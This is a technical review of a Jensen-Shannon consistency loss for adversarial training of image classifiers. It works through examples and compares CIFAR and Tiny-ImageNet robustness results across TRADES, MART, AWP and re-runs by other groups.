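The divergence is zero only when the two predictions are identical, and swapping p and q does not change it. Its maximum is log 2, about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms, which it reaches when no class has positive probability in both predictions. The plain divergence KL(p‖q) grows without limit as q's probability for a class to which p assigns high probability approaches zero. Averaging prevents this, since m_k is never less than half of p_k.

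### A worked example with three classes

Suppose the true class is the first of three, and the network gives logits (2, 1, 0) for one attacked view and (1, 2, 0) for the other. The attack failed on the first view and succeeded on the second.

At τ = 1, the softmax gives

- p = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090)
- q = (0.245, 0.665, 0.090)
- m = (0.455, 0.455, 0.090)

The third class contributes nothing, because both predictions give it the same probability. The other two give

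$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=0.665\,\log\frac{0.665}{0.455}+0.245\,\log\frac{0.245}{0.455}\approx0.253-0.152=0.101$$

By symmetry KL(q‖m) has the same value, so the divergence is about 0.101 nats.

At τ = 0.5, the logits double to (4, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), which sharpens the predictions to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) and (0.117, 0.867, 0.016). The divergence rises to about 0.323 nats, so the penalty for the same disagreement more than triples.

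Lowering the temperature τ instead shrinks the divergence when two views agree on the class but differ in confidence. For logits (3, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0), the first class gets probabilities of 0.909 and 0.987 at τ = 1, and the divergence is 0.017 nats. At τ = 0.5 the divergence falls to 0.0015 nats, because both probabilities are close to 1. A low temperature therefore makes the penalty depend more on which class the network predicts and less on its confidence.

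The complete loss for the first pair of logits also includes the cross-entropy, which is 0.408 on the first view and 1.408 on the second, an average of 0.908. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the total is 0.908 + 0.323 = 1.231. If both views had logits (1, 2, 0), both predictions would be wrong, but the penalty would be zero and the total would be 1.408. The consistency term measures only how closely the two predictions agree, so the cross-entropy is needed to make them correct.

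### Attaching the loss to TRADES and MART

Other training methods need only one change: their own loss, computed on each of the two views and averaged, takes the place of the cross-entropy. For TRADES, the objective becomes

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(T_i(x)),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(T_i(x))\,\|\,f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{JS}$$

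and for MART it becomes

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i),y\big)+\gamma\big(1-f_\theta^{(y)}(T_i(x))\big)\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(T_i(x))\,\|\,f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{JS}$$

In both formulas, JS stands for the same divergence between the two attacked views as before. Each method also keeps its own attack.

With TRADES, the KL terms pull each attacked view's prediction towards that of its clean view, and the consistency term pulls the two attacked views' predictions together. This indirectly links the predictions for the two clean views, which are augmented differently. Standard AT has no clean predictions in its loss, so the consistency term is the only link between predictions.

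### Which views should agree

Earlier consistency methods compared clean augmented images. To test whether attacking the images matters, Tack and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using standard AT and AutoAugment, and changed only the pair of views that the loss compares. The table gives final robust accuracy under PGD-100.

| Views that the loss compares | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
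| None (augmentation only) | 55.18 |
| Two clean views | 53.11 |
| One clean view and one attacked view | 53.20 |
| Two attacked views | 56.38 |

Comparing two attacked views adds 1.20 points to augmentation alone. Both alternatives are about 2 points worse than using no consistency loss. Over five random seeds, the full method's accuracy under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The loss also helped on unattacked images with ordinary defects such as blur or snow, reducing the mean corruption error from 23.38% with AutoAugment alone to 22.06%.

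The gain under AutoAttack may be smaller. With AutoAugment alone, Li and Spratling's network ended at 48.71% under AutoAttack, while the five-seed mean for the consistency loss is 48.87%. This 0.16-point difference is well below the 1.20-point gain, but such a small difference is inconclusive because the figures come from different research groups.

Matching clean views is not always harmful. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, present DAJAT, which trains on one copy of each image with the base augmentation and one to three copies with AutoAugment. It applies a TRADES loss to every copy, uses adversarial weight perturbation, and adds a Jensen-Shannon term across the clean predictions. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without that term and tested it with GAMA, a gradient attack whose results on this network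 are within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's.

| Copies with AutoAugment | Clean, without JS (%) | Clean, with JS (%) | Robust, without JS (%) | Robust, with JS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.55 | 85.60 | 51.45 | 51.27 |
| 2 | 85.07 | 85.99 | 51.53 | 51.71 |
| 3 | 85.31 | 86.67 | 51.67 | 51.81 |

The consistency term on clean views raised clean accuracy by about one percentage point and barely changed robustness. The use of TRADES may explain why the term did no damage here. TRADES already ties each attacked prediction to its clean one, so agreement between clean views carries over to the attacked views. Standard AT has no such tie, so a network can satisfy a penalty on clean views while its attacked predictions remain far apart.

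### How much the temperature matters

Tack and colleagues chose a temperature of τ = 0.5 after trying five values with standard AT. The table shows their PGD-100 results beside the divergence at each temperature for the worked example's logits, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0).

| τ | Robust accuracy (%) | Divergence in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.38 | 0.323 |
| 0.8 | 56.22 | 0.153 |
| 1.0 | 55.79 | 0.101 |
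| 2.0 | 56.04 | 0.025 |
| 5.0 | 55.57 | 0.004 |

The paper describes the benefit of sharpening as significant, but the evidence for it is modest. Results vary by only 0.81 points across the five temperatures, and τ = 2 did better than τ = 1, which we would not expect if sharpening simply helped. All five temperatures beat the 55.18% of augmentation alone. The choice of views matters far more than the temperature, since replacing one attacked view with a clean one lowers the result by over 3 points.

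The sweep keeps λ fixed, so a higher temperature shrinks the penalty as well as softening the predictions. In the worked example, the penalty at τ = 5 is almost 90 times smaller than at τ = 0.5. A network trained at τ = 5 therefore has hardly any consistency loss, so its accuracy is close to that of augmentation alone. Part of the apparent benefit of sharpening could come from a stronger penalty, and separating the two effects would require retuning λ at each temperature.

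### Adding a third, mildly augmented view

AugMix, an earlier method by Hendrycks and colleagues for ordinary training, also uses a Jensen-Shannon loss, but over three versions of an image. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) uses the same loss and gives its formula. One term trains the network to predict the label from the original image. A second term, with a weight of 12, measures how far the network's predictions on the original and two augmented copies are from their mean.

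Tack and colleagues adapted this loss to adversarial training by attacking all three versions, one with only the base augmentation and two with AutoAugment. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 52.87% at the best checkpoint and 48.08% at the last. It was 52.67% and 44.86% for standard AT with the base augmentation, and 57.39% and 56.38% for the two-view loss. The three-view loss therefore removed less than half of standard AT's drop from the best checkpoint to the last, and barely changed accuracy at the best checkpoint.

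They conjecture that a consistency loss in adversarial training must not include views with only the base augmentation, but the size of the shortfall suggests that something else may be involved. AutoAugment with no consistency loss ends at 55.18%, about 7 points above the three-view version, although two of the three views also use AutoAugment. The classification loss may be one reason. AugMix applies it only to the original image. If the adapted version did the same, its cross-entropy came only from images with the base augmentation, the setting in which robust overfitting is severe.

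DAJAT is a useful comparison because its consistency term always includes a view with the base augmentation, and its robustness does not suffer. However, it uses separate batch normalisation layers for the two kinds of view. These layers rescale a network's internal signals using their mean and variance, which differ between images with strong colour changes and images that are only cropped and flipped. Addepalli and colleagues tested this separation with three AutoAugment copies. Robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57% when all views shared a single set of layers, and to 4.20% when they also removed the Jensen-Shannon term.

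So a consistency loss can work with a view that has the base augmentation, at least when the network normalises that view separately. The conjecture may still hold for networks with shared layers, like the one in the three-view test. DAJAT can't settle this because it also differs from that test in other ways, including its training loss, attacks and use of clean views in the consistency term.

### Squared error, KL or Jensen-Shannon

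Tack and colleagues compared the Jensen-Shannon divergence with two other measures of disagreement: the plain KL divergence and the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities. They trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 with TRADES and reported final accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Consistency loss | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD-100 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.87 | 50.83 | 46.32 | 4.51 |
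| Squared error | 83.05 | 54.32 | 47.30 | 7.02 |
| KL | 82.70 | 53.58 | 43.25 | 10.33 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 83.63 | 55.00 | 47.68 | 7.32 |

Jensen-Shannon performs best in all three tests, but it leads squared error by only 0.38 points under AutoAttack, which is too small a gap to be convincing without repeated runs. The comparison is also uneven because the Jensen-Shannon loss uses sharpened predictions, while the formulas for squared error and KL use the ordinary ones.

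Every consistency loss in the table improves the PGD-100 result more than the AutoAttack result. Jensen-Shannon gains 4.17 points over plain TRADES under PGD-100 and 1.36 under AutoAttack. KL has the largest gap, gaining 2.75 points under PGD-100 but losing 3.07 under AutoAttack.

The exact formula seems to matter little under PGD. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) tests DAIR-SQ, which penalises the difference between the losses on two versions of an image instead of the difference between the full predictions. In the set-up of Tack and colleagues with standard AT, DAIR-SQ reached 56.68% under PGD-20 and Jensen-Shannon 56.51% in models chosen for clean accuracy. In models chosen for PGD-20 accuracy, Jensen-Shannon was ahead, with 57.53% against 57.22%. The Jensen-Shannon figures match those Tack and colleagues had published, so only the DAIR-SQ results are new.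 The comparison does not include AutoAttack, the test in which the KL loss failed.

### Low confidence and the failure of KL

Tack and colleagues noticed that the KL loss made the network's confidence in its predictions extremely low. Its average confidence on clean images was 0.37, while the other networks in the comparison all averaged above 0.56. They conjecture that very low confidence leaves a network vulnerable to AutoAttack.

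The formula for KL suggests that confidence falls because the loss has no upper bound. In the worked example at τ = 1, KL is 0.42 nats, about four times the Jensen-Shannon value of 0.101. If the network makes a confident prediction on one view and the attack on the other view succeeds, the loss becomes very large. The network can avoid this by spreading its probability over many classes, which keeps every pair of predictions similar. TRADES already favours low confidence for the same reason, so a KL consistency loss strengthens that tendency.

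It is less clear whether low confidence makes the network easier to fool. It may instead make PGD worse at finding the perturbations that fool it. In that case, the 43.25% under AutoAttack is close to the network's real robustness and the 53.58% under PGD-100 is inflated. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) documents this effect in text classifiers. Some models in its experiments differed from a baseline only in the temperature of their predictions, so they chose the same classes with far higher or lower confidence. They appeared much more robust because the extreme confidence levels disrupted the search for adversarial examples.

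A similar disruption is plausible for PGD on images. If z_k is the logit of class k, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

PGD follows a mixture of directions, one towards each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability p_k. If one wrong class dominates, PGD heads towards it, but if the network spreads its probability over nine wrong classes, PGD may reach none of them. AutoAttack avoids this problem because two of its attacks target the wrong classes one at a time.

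The pattern also resembles gradient masking, in which the gradient is almost zero for an image that an attacker could still alter to fool the network. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), a typical sign is that a network withstands PGD but not FAB, Square Attack or the version of Auto-PGD that uses ratios of logit differences. The paper finds this sign in GAIR-AT, another adversarial training method. The KL loss has only a combined AutoAttack figure, so it is unclear which of the four attacks lowered the accuracy. A gap between PGD and AutoAttack does not prove masking either, since every network in the table has one.

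Multiplying the trained network's logits by a constant greater than 1 could separate the two explanations, because it raises the network's confidence without changing any predicted class. If PGD-100 accuracy then fell towards 43%, the original attack would have been failing. If it stayed near 53%, the weakness would be one that PGD on cross-entropy misses even at normal confidence.

### What the second attack costs

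Attacking two views of every image doubles the computation per epoch. Standard AT with PGD-10 computes 11 gradients per image in each epoch, and using two views raises this to 22. Over 200 epochs, the total increases from 2,200 to 4,400 gradients per image.

Halving the number of epochs cancels the extra computation with almost no loss in robustness. When Tack and colleagues trained with standard AT and the consistency loss for 100 epochs, accuracy was 56.10% under PGD-100 and 48.50% under AutoAttack. After 200 epochs, it was 56.38% and 48.57%. The AutoAttack difference of 0.07 points is half the standard deviation over five seeds.

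The run with AutoAugment and no consistency loss ended at 55.18% under PGD-100. If it attacked one view per image for 200 epochs, as standard AT does, it used about as much computation as the 100-epoch run with the consistency loss. With computation matched in this way, the consistency loss is ahead by 0.92 points, compared with 1.20 when it uses twice as much computation.

Using extra computation for a second view is not always better than using it for longer training. Addepalli and colleagues trained one network for 110 epochs with the Jensen-Shannon term on two copies of each image, both with the base augmentation, and another for 220 epochs on a single copy. The two-copy network was slightly less robust under the GAMA attack (49.88% against 50.31%) but had higher clean accuracy (83.93% against 83.05%). Combining one copy with the base augmentation and one with AutoAugment gave 51.27%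 robust accuracy after 110 epochs, so the second copy improved robustness only when its augmentation differed from the first copy's.

Shorter attacks also save time. DAJAT takes two attack steps per copy instead of ten. Using so few steps normally makes training unstable, so DAJAT raises the perturbation budget gradually, lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve and averages the weights. On a ResNet-18 with two GPUs, an epoch with one base copy and one AutoAugment copy took 160 seconds. Standard AT with ten steps and a single copy took 182 seconds, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation took 228.

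## How much test robustness does the consistency loss add to each training method?

On CIFAR-10, adding the consistency loss and AutoAugment to standard AT raises a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 8 points at the end of training. Early stopping alone provides most of that gain. Compared with an early-stopped baseline, the gain is about 1 point for standard AT and 2 for MART, while TRADES becomes less robust.

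Tack and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. Their baselines use only the base augmentation, while the networks with the consistency loss also use AutoAugment, so the figures below reflect both changes. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack. PRN-18 is the PreAct-ResNet-18, and WRN-34-10 is a much larger Wide ResNet.

| Dataset, network | Method | Baseline, best | Baseline, last | With loss, best | With loss, last |
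|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | Standard AT | 47.63 | 40.43 | 49.05 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | TRADES | 49.32 | 46.32 | 49.01 | 47.68 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | MART | 46.74 | 43.46 | 48.95 | 48.91 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Standard AT | 51.24 | 45.62 | 54.08 | 52.36 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.02 | 46.17 | 53.11 | 51.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | MART | 50.62 | 44.96 | 53.33 | 52.41 |
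| CIFAR-100, PRN-18 | Standard AT | 25.38 | 19.85 | 25.52 | 24.55 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PRN-18 | Standard AT | 16.03 | 9.63 | 16.90 | 15.69 |

The best-to-last drop shrinks in all eight rows. For MART on the small network it almost disappears, falling from 3.28 points to 0.04.

### Last, best and early-stopped comparisons

These results allow three comparisons, which give very different impressions of the method. All differences are in percentage points.

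| Dataset, network | Method | Last against last | Best against best | Last with loss against best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | Standard AT | +8.14 | +1.42 | +0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | TRADES | +1.36 | −0.31 | −1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, PRN-18 | MART | +5.45 | +2.21 | +2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Standard AT | +6.74 | +2.84 | +1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | +5.77 | +0.09 | −1.08 |
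| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | MART | +7.45 | +2.71 | +1.79 |
| CIFAR-100, PRN-18 | Standard AT | +4.70 | +0.14 | −0.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PRN-18 | Standard AT | +6.06 | +0.87 | −0.34 |

Comparing the last checkpoints is fair only if nobody monitors robustness during training. Tack and colleagues emphasise this comparison, which produces the largest gains, because they are studying robust overfitting. With early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint from each run, the loss adds between 1.4 and 2.8 points for standard AT and MART on CIFAR-10, and less than 1 point everywhere else.

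The last column shows whether the loss can replace early stopping in practice. It can for standard AT and MART on CIFAR-10, where robustness is 1 to 2 points higher than with early stopping. The loss falls short for TRADES on both networks and for standard AT on the two datasets with more classes, although the shortfall on Tiny-ImageNet is only 34 of 10,000 test images. Choosing the baseline's checkpoint on the test images introduces a bias, but it was about 0.2 points in the experiment by Rice and colleagues, which is too small to change the sign of any result in the column.

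The loss has a much clearer advantage in clean accuracy. In the same practical test, the final network with the loss has higher clean accuracy than the early-stopped baseline in all eight cases, by between 1.50 points (TRADES on the small network) and 6.43 points (MART on the same network). On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 0.83 points lower and its clean accuracy is 5.63 points higher. Many users would accept that trade-off, since defences often reduce clean accuracy to gain robustness.

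### PGD exaggerates the gain

The choice of attack matters almost as much as the choice of checkpoint. The next table compares three attacks on the small network trained with standard AT. CW∞ takes PGD steps but replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the margin between the true class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit.

| Attack | Baseline, best (%) | Baseline, last (%) | With loss, last (%) | Gain over last baseline | Gain over best baseline |
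|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 52.67 | 44.86 | 56.38 | 11.52 | 3.71 |
| CW∞ | 50.66 | 44.31 | 52.45 | 8.14 | 1.79 |
| AutoAttack | 47.63 | 40.43 | 48.57 | 8.14 | 0.94 |

For the baseline's last checkpoint, accuracy is 4.4 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. With the consistency loss and augmentation, the gap is 7.8 points. This gap widens in all eight rows of the main table, by 1.5 to 6.3 points, so using PGD results alone would overestimate the benefit in every row.

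The cause may be that PGD is less effective with cross-entropy on these networks, possibly because their predictions are less confident. CW∞, which differs from PGD mainly in the loss it attacks, shows the same gain as AutoAttack at the last checkpoint, 8.14 points. The two do not always match, however. For MART on the WRN-34-10, the gain at the last checkpoint is 9.41 points under CW∞ and 7.45 under AutoAttack.

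### Transferred attacks and random seeds

Tack and colleagues offer a transfer attack as evidence that the method does more than hide useful gradients from the attacker. They computed adversarial examples on a WRN-34-10 trained with standard AT, then tested the small networks on those images. This attack never uses the target network's gradients, so hiding them would not stop it.

| Method | PGD-100, baseline (%) | PGD-100, with loss (%) | CW∞, baseline (%) | CW∞, with loss (%) |
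|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 68.25 | 74.21 | 79.24 | 83.19 |
| TRADES | 68.96 | 70.91 | 77.60 | 79.77 |
| MART | 69.19 | 72.20 | 77.95 | 79.95 |

The consistency loss improves test robustness in every case. Transferred attacks are much weaker than direct ones. Standard AT with the loss keeps 74.21% accuracy under transferred PGD-100, but 56.38% when PGD-100 attacks the model directly. If the model's gradients were useless to an attacker, the direct attack should have been the weaker one.

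That argues against severe masking but does not establish how much of the PGD gain is real. An attack that leaves three-quarters of the images correctly classified is too weak to determine whether the true robust accuracy is nearer 56% or 48%. Part of the improvement also reflects higher clean accuracy. For standard AT, the loss raised clean accuracy by 1.88 points, almost half the size of the 3.95-point gain under transferred CW∞. AutoAttack is more informative on both counts because it includes a gradient-free search and the gain remains.

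Over five seeds, the final checkpoints of standard AT on CIFAR-10 averaged 40.71% under AutoAttack without the consistency loss and 48.87% with it, a difference far too large to be random variation between runs. Tack and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for TRADES, MART, the larger network or the best checkpoints, where the differences are small enough for repeated runs to matter. Li and Spratling measured a standard deviation of 0.57 points for the early-stopped baseline, so a lead of 0.94 points over a single run of that baseline is only suggestive.

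### Results with ℓ2 training

Tack and colleagues also trained the small network against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255 and tested it against the same kind of attack. Here they added only colour changes and Cutout to the base augmentation, instead of the full AutoAugment. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy (%).

| Dataset | Method | Baseline, best | Baseline, last | With loss, last | Last with loss against best baseline |
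|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard AT | 65.07 | 61.88 | 68.07 | +3.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 68.14 | 64.28 | 70.39 | +2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 65.66 | 62.63 | 68.29 | +2.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard AT | 37.79 | 34.98 | 37.76 | −0.03 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard AT | 34.46 | 33.13 | 33.56 | −0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, these gains over early stopping are larger than the ℓ∞ gains, and TRADES benefits too. For standard AT at the last checkpoint, the PGD and AutoAttack results differ by 1.48 points without the loss and 1.78 with it.

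The consistency loss may therefore be compatible with TRADES, and the poor ℓ∞ results may come from pairing TRADES with AutoAugment. The experiment changed both the norm and the augmentation, so it cannot separate their effects.

The Tiny-ImageNet result is an exception to the claim that the loss reduces robust overfitting. AutoAttack accuracy fell by 3.43 points with the loss, from 36.99% at the best checkpoint to 33.56% at the last, compared with 1.33 points for the baseline. The best-checkpoint figures for standard AT with the loss on CIFAR-10 may be unreliable, because the clean, PGD-20 and PGD-100 accuracies match those of TRADES with the loss to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The comparison in the table does not use those figures.

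### Re-runs by other groups

Two other groups have each re-run the method to compare it with one of their own. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and reported robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, so their results correspond to the best-against-best comparison.

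| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Robust generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 83.62 | 50.79 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| Standard AT with loss | 84.73 | 54.90 | 49.16 | 17.64 |
| TRADES | 82.69 | 53.28 | 49.57 | 26.17 |
| TRADES with loss | 82.94 | 54.38 | 49.34 | 12.25 |

Adding the consistency loss raises test accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.20 points for standard AT and lowers it by 0.23 points for TRADES, similar to the original experiments. The gain for standard AT is larger than the original 1.42 points mainly because the baseline is weaker than the original one. The networks trained with the consistency loss differ by only 0.11 points between the two sets of experiments. Under PGD-100, TRADES gains 1.10 points.

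Zhang and colleagues measured the last column with PGD-10 at the end of training. Of the nine methods they compared, TRADES with the consistency loss has the smallest gap, but it is no more robust than plain TRADES, so a narrow gap does not necessarily mean better robustness. They describe using random crops and flips but do not say whether their re-run kept AutoAugment, so it is hard to tell exactly what they reproduced.

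More recently, Wang and colleagues re-tested the consistency loss with Tack and colleagues' code, averaging three runs for each result. They chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy and tested only the standard AT version.

| Dataset | Network | Standard AT, AutoAttack (%) | With loss, AutoAttack (%) | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 46.74 ± 0.37 | 47.72 ± 0.22 | +0.98 | +0.50 |
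| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 50.96 ± 0.26 | 50.83 ± 0.37 | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.02 ± 0.19 | 25.39 ± 0.30 | +0.37 | +1.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 27.27 ± 0.20 | 27.74 ± 0.31 | +0.47 | +0.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 17.07 ± 0.17 | 17.60 ± 0.23 | +0.53 | +0.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 20.00 ± 0.16 | 20.64 ± 0.22 | +0.64 | +2.33 |

With the consistency loss, robust accuracy rises in five of the six settings, but by less than a point each time. The gains on CIFAR-100 are close to the variation between runs. The results differ most from the original on the large CIFAR-10 network, where Tack and colleagues found a gain of 2.84 points at the best checkpoint and there was none in this re-run, though the two Wide ResNets differ in depth.

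Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency methods shrink the robust generalisation gap late in training but only slightly improve the best checkpoint. They add that such methods usually lower clean accuracy, but in their own results for this loss, it rose in five of the six settings.

Their small CIFAR-10 network with the consistency loss also scored only 51.68% under PGD-100, compared with 57.39% for the original at its best checkpoint. Tack and colleagues had reached 55.18% with AutoAugment and no consistency loss. Milder augmentation or a change in some other training setting in the re-run would explain the shortfall.

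In the same data, plain TRADES reached 47.62% under AutoAttack on the small CIFAR-10 network, so adding the loss to standard AT gave almost exactly the same robustness as switching to TRADES. Clean accuracy was 83.42% for standard AT with the loss and 79.67% for TRADES. On the WRN-28-10, TRADES was about one percentage point more robust than standard AT with the loss.

Differences this small are risky to compare across papers. Early-stopped standard AT on an 18-layer ResNet scores 46.74% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 46.96% in Zhang and colleagues', 47.63% in the original paper and 48.21% in Li and Spratling's. That spread of about 1.5 points is larger than the gain over early stopping in the original paper. Only comparisons between networks that one group trained in the same way can reliably measure what the loss adds.

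### How much of the gain comes from AutoAugment?

Tack and colleagues measured the effects of the consistency loss and the augmentation separately for standard AT, but only against PGD attacks and common image corruptions. Accuracy under PGD-100 at the last checkpoint rose by 11.52 points, of which the loss accounts for 1.20 and AutoAugment for the rest. The loss accounts for most of the improvement on corruptions such as blur and snow, at 1.32 points of the 1.97-point fall in mean corruption error.

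The split is much less certain under AutoAttack. The next table combines the final accuracies (%) from two groups. A dash means that neither the group nor its paper gives a figure.

| Training method and source | Base augmentation | AutoAugment | AutoAugment and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, Tack and colleagues | 40.43 | – | 48.57 |
| Standard AT, Li and Spratling | 42.46 | 48.71 | – |
| TRADES, Tack and colleagues | 46.32 | 46.03 | 47.68 |

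For standard AT, the answer depends on how one compares the first two rows. A direct comparison of final accuracies shows no gain from the consistency loss. Relative to each laboratory's own baseline, AutoAugment alone gained 6.25 points in one and AutoAugment with the loss gained 8.14 in the other, which would leave about 1.9 points for the loss. Neither comparison is sound enough to settle the question, but in both, most of the gain comes from AutoAugment.

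The results are similar for the best checkpoints. AutoAugment alone raised the robustness of Li and Spratling's best checkpoint by 0.94 points, and AutoAugment with the consistency loss raised that of Tack and colleagues' best checkpoint by 1.42. By these figures, the loss adds at most about half a point for someone who already uses AutoAugment and early stopping.

TRADES is the only method for which a single group measured all three versions with AutoAttack, and its gain came from the loss, not from AutoAugment. AutoAugment lowered final accuracy by 0.29 points, and adding the loss raised it by 1.65. However, delaying AutoAugment until epoch 100, without the loss, did 0.82 points better than adding the loss. The loss may therefore help TRADES partly by repairing the damage from using AutoAugment too early. Tack and colleagues report no run that combines the delayed schedule with the loss.

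Comparing four networks, trained with base augmentation or AutoAugment and with or without the consistency loss, would resolve most of this. The experiment should repeat training over several seeds and measure robustness with AutoAttack. All four networks should train on two attacked views of each image, because otherwise the benefit of seeing a second view could be mistaken for a benefit of making the two predictions agree.

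### Comparison with adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. It attacks the weights as well as the images to produce a flat loss, meaning one that rises little when the weights change slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that Wu, Xia and Wang had found that networks with a flatter loss often have a smaller robust generalisation gap.

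A simple example shows what flatness means. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½cv², where v is the change in a single weight. With c = 100, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With c = 1, the same change raises it by only 0.005. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the second minimum, since both have the same loss at v = 0. AWP does prefer it, because it minimises the loss after the worst small change to the weights:

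$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\rho\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ_l holds the weights of layer l, v_l is the change to them, and ρ is a small number that keeps each change in proportion to the size of the layer. One training step works as follows:

1. Attack the images with PGD, as in standard AT.
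2. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on those attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and update the original weights with that gradient.

With PGD-10 and a single step on the weights, AWP needs about 12 gradient computations per image, compared with 22 for two attacked views.

Tack and colleagues compared AWP with their loss on the small network, applying each to standard AT. The figures are accuracies (%) for fully trained networks.

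| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | CW∞ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 80.34 | 55.39 | 52.31 | 49.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency loss | 86.45 | 56.38 | 52.45 | 48.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 52.91 | 30.06 | 26.42 | 24.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency loss | 62.73 | 30.62 | 27.63 | 24.55 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AWP | 40.25 | 20.64 | 18.05 | 15.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Consistency loss | 50.15 | 21.24 | 19.08 | 15.69 |

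Under PGD-100, the consistency loss gives higher robust accuracy than AWP on all three datasets. Under AutoAttack, AWP leads by 1.03 points on CIFAR-10, and the consistency loss leads by 0.23 and 0.43 points on the other two. Those last two leads are too small to rely on, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than either. The CIFAR-100 baseline ended at 18.93% in this comparison and at 19.85% in the main results.

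The consistency loss's large advantage over AWP in clean accuracy, between 6 and 10 points, may be partly due to how AWP was run. In Tack and colleagues' experiment, AWP lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.57% to 80.34%. When Li and Spratling trained the same architecture with AWP, its clean accuracy was 84.39%, slightly above their own baseline's 83.99%, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 49.95%. The consistency loss leads that version by only 2 points in clean accuracy and trails it by 1.4 points in robustness.

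The comparison also appears to use the base augmentation for AWP but AutoAugment for the consistency loss. AWP can use stronger augmentation too. Li and Spratling combined it with the weak version of IDBH and reached 52.27% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, compared with 50.57% for AWP alone and 50.34% for weak IDBH alone. AWP and augmentation evidently improve robustness in different ways, so there is little reason to use only one.

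The consistency loss has its clearest advantage over AWP when training images are scarce. Tack and colleagues trained models with each method on 10%, 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10. With 10%, or 5,000 images, the loss reached 41.2% robust accuracy and AWP reached 34.7%. They measured this with PGD-100, which overstates the loss's advantage. On the full dataset, the loss leads AWP by 0.99 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 1.03 under AutoAttack. If PGD-100 overstated the lead by the same 2 points or so here, the loss would still be about 4.5 points ahead.

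Tack and colleagues attribute this advantage to the variety from augmentation, so AWP with AutoAugment might close much of the gap. Still, a method that works without early stopping is most useful on small datasets, because holding out 1,000 images to choose a checkpoint, as Rice and colleagues did, would take a fifth of a 5,000-image training set.

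## What other kinds of consistency reduce robust overfitting?

Some consistency losses compare an attacked image's predictions with those for the clean image, the network's own earlier predictions or the predictions of a separate teacher network, rather than with those for a second attacked view. Addepalli and colleagues' DAJAT compares copies of an image that have simple augmentation with copies that have complex augmentation.

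| Method | Predictions that should agree | Measure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean–attacked loss | One network's predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy | KL or squared error |
| Temporal ensembling | The prediction for the attacked image and a running average of earlier predictions for that image | Squared error |
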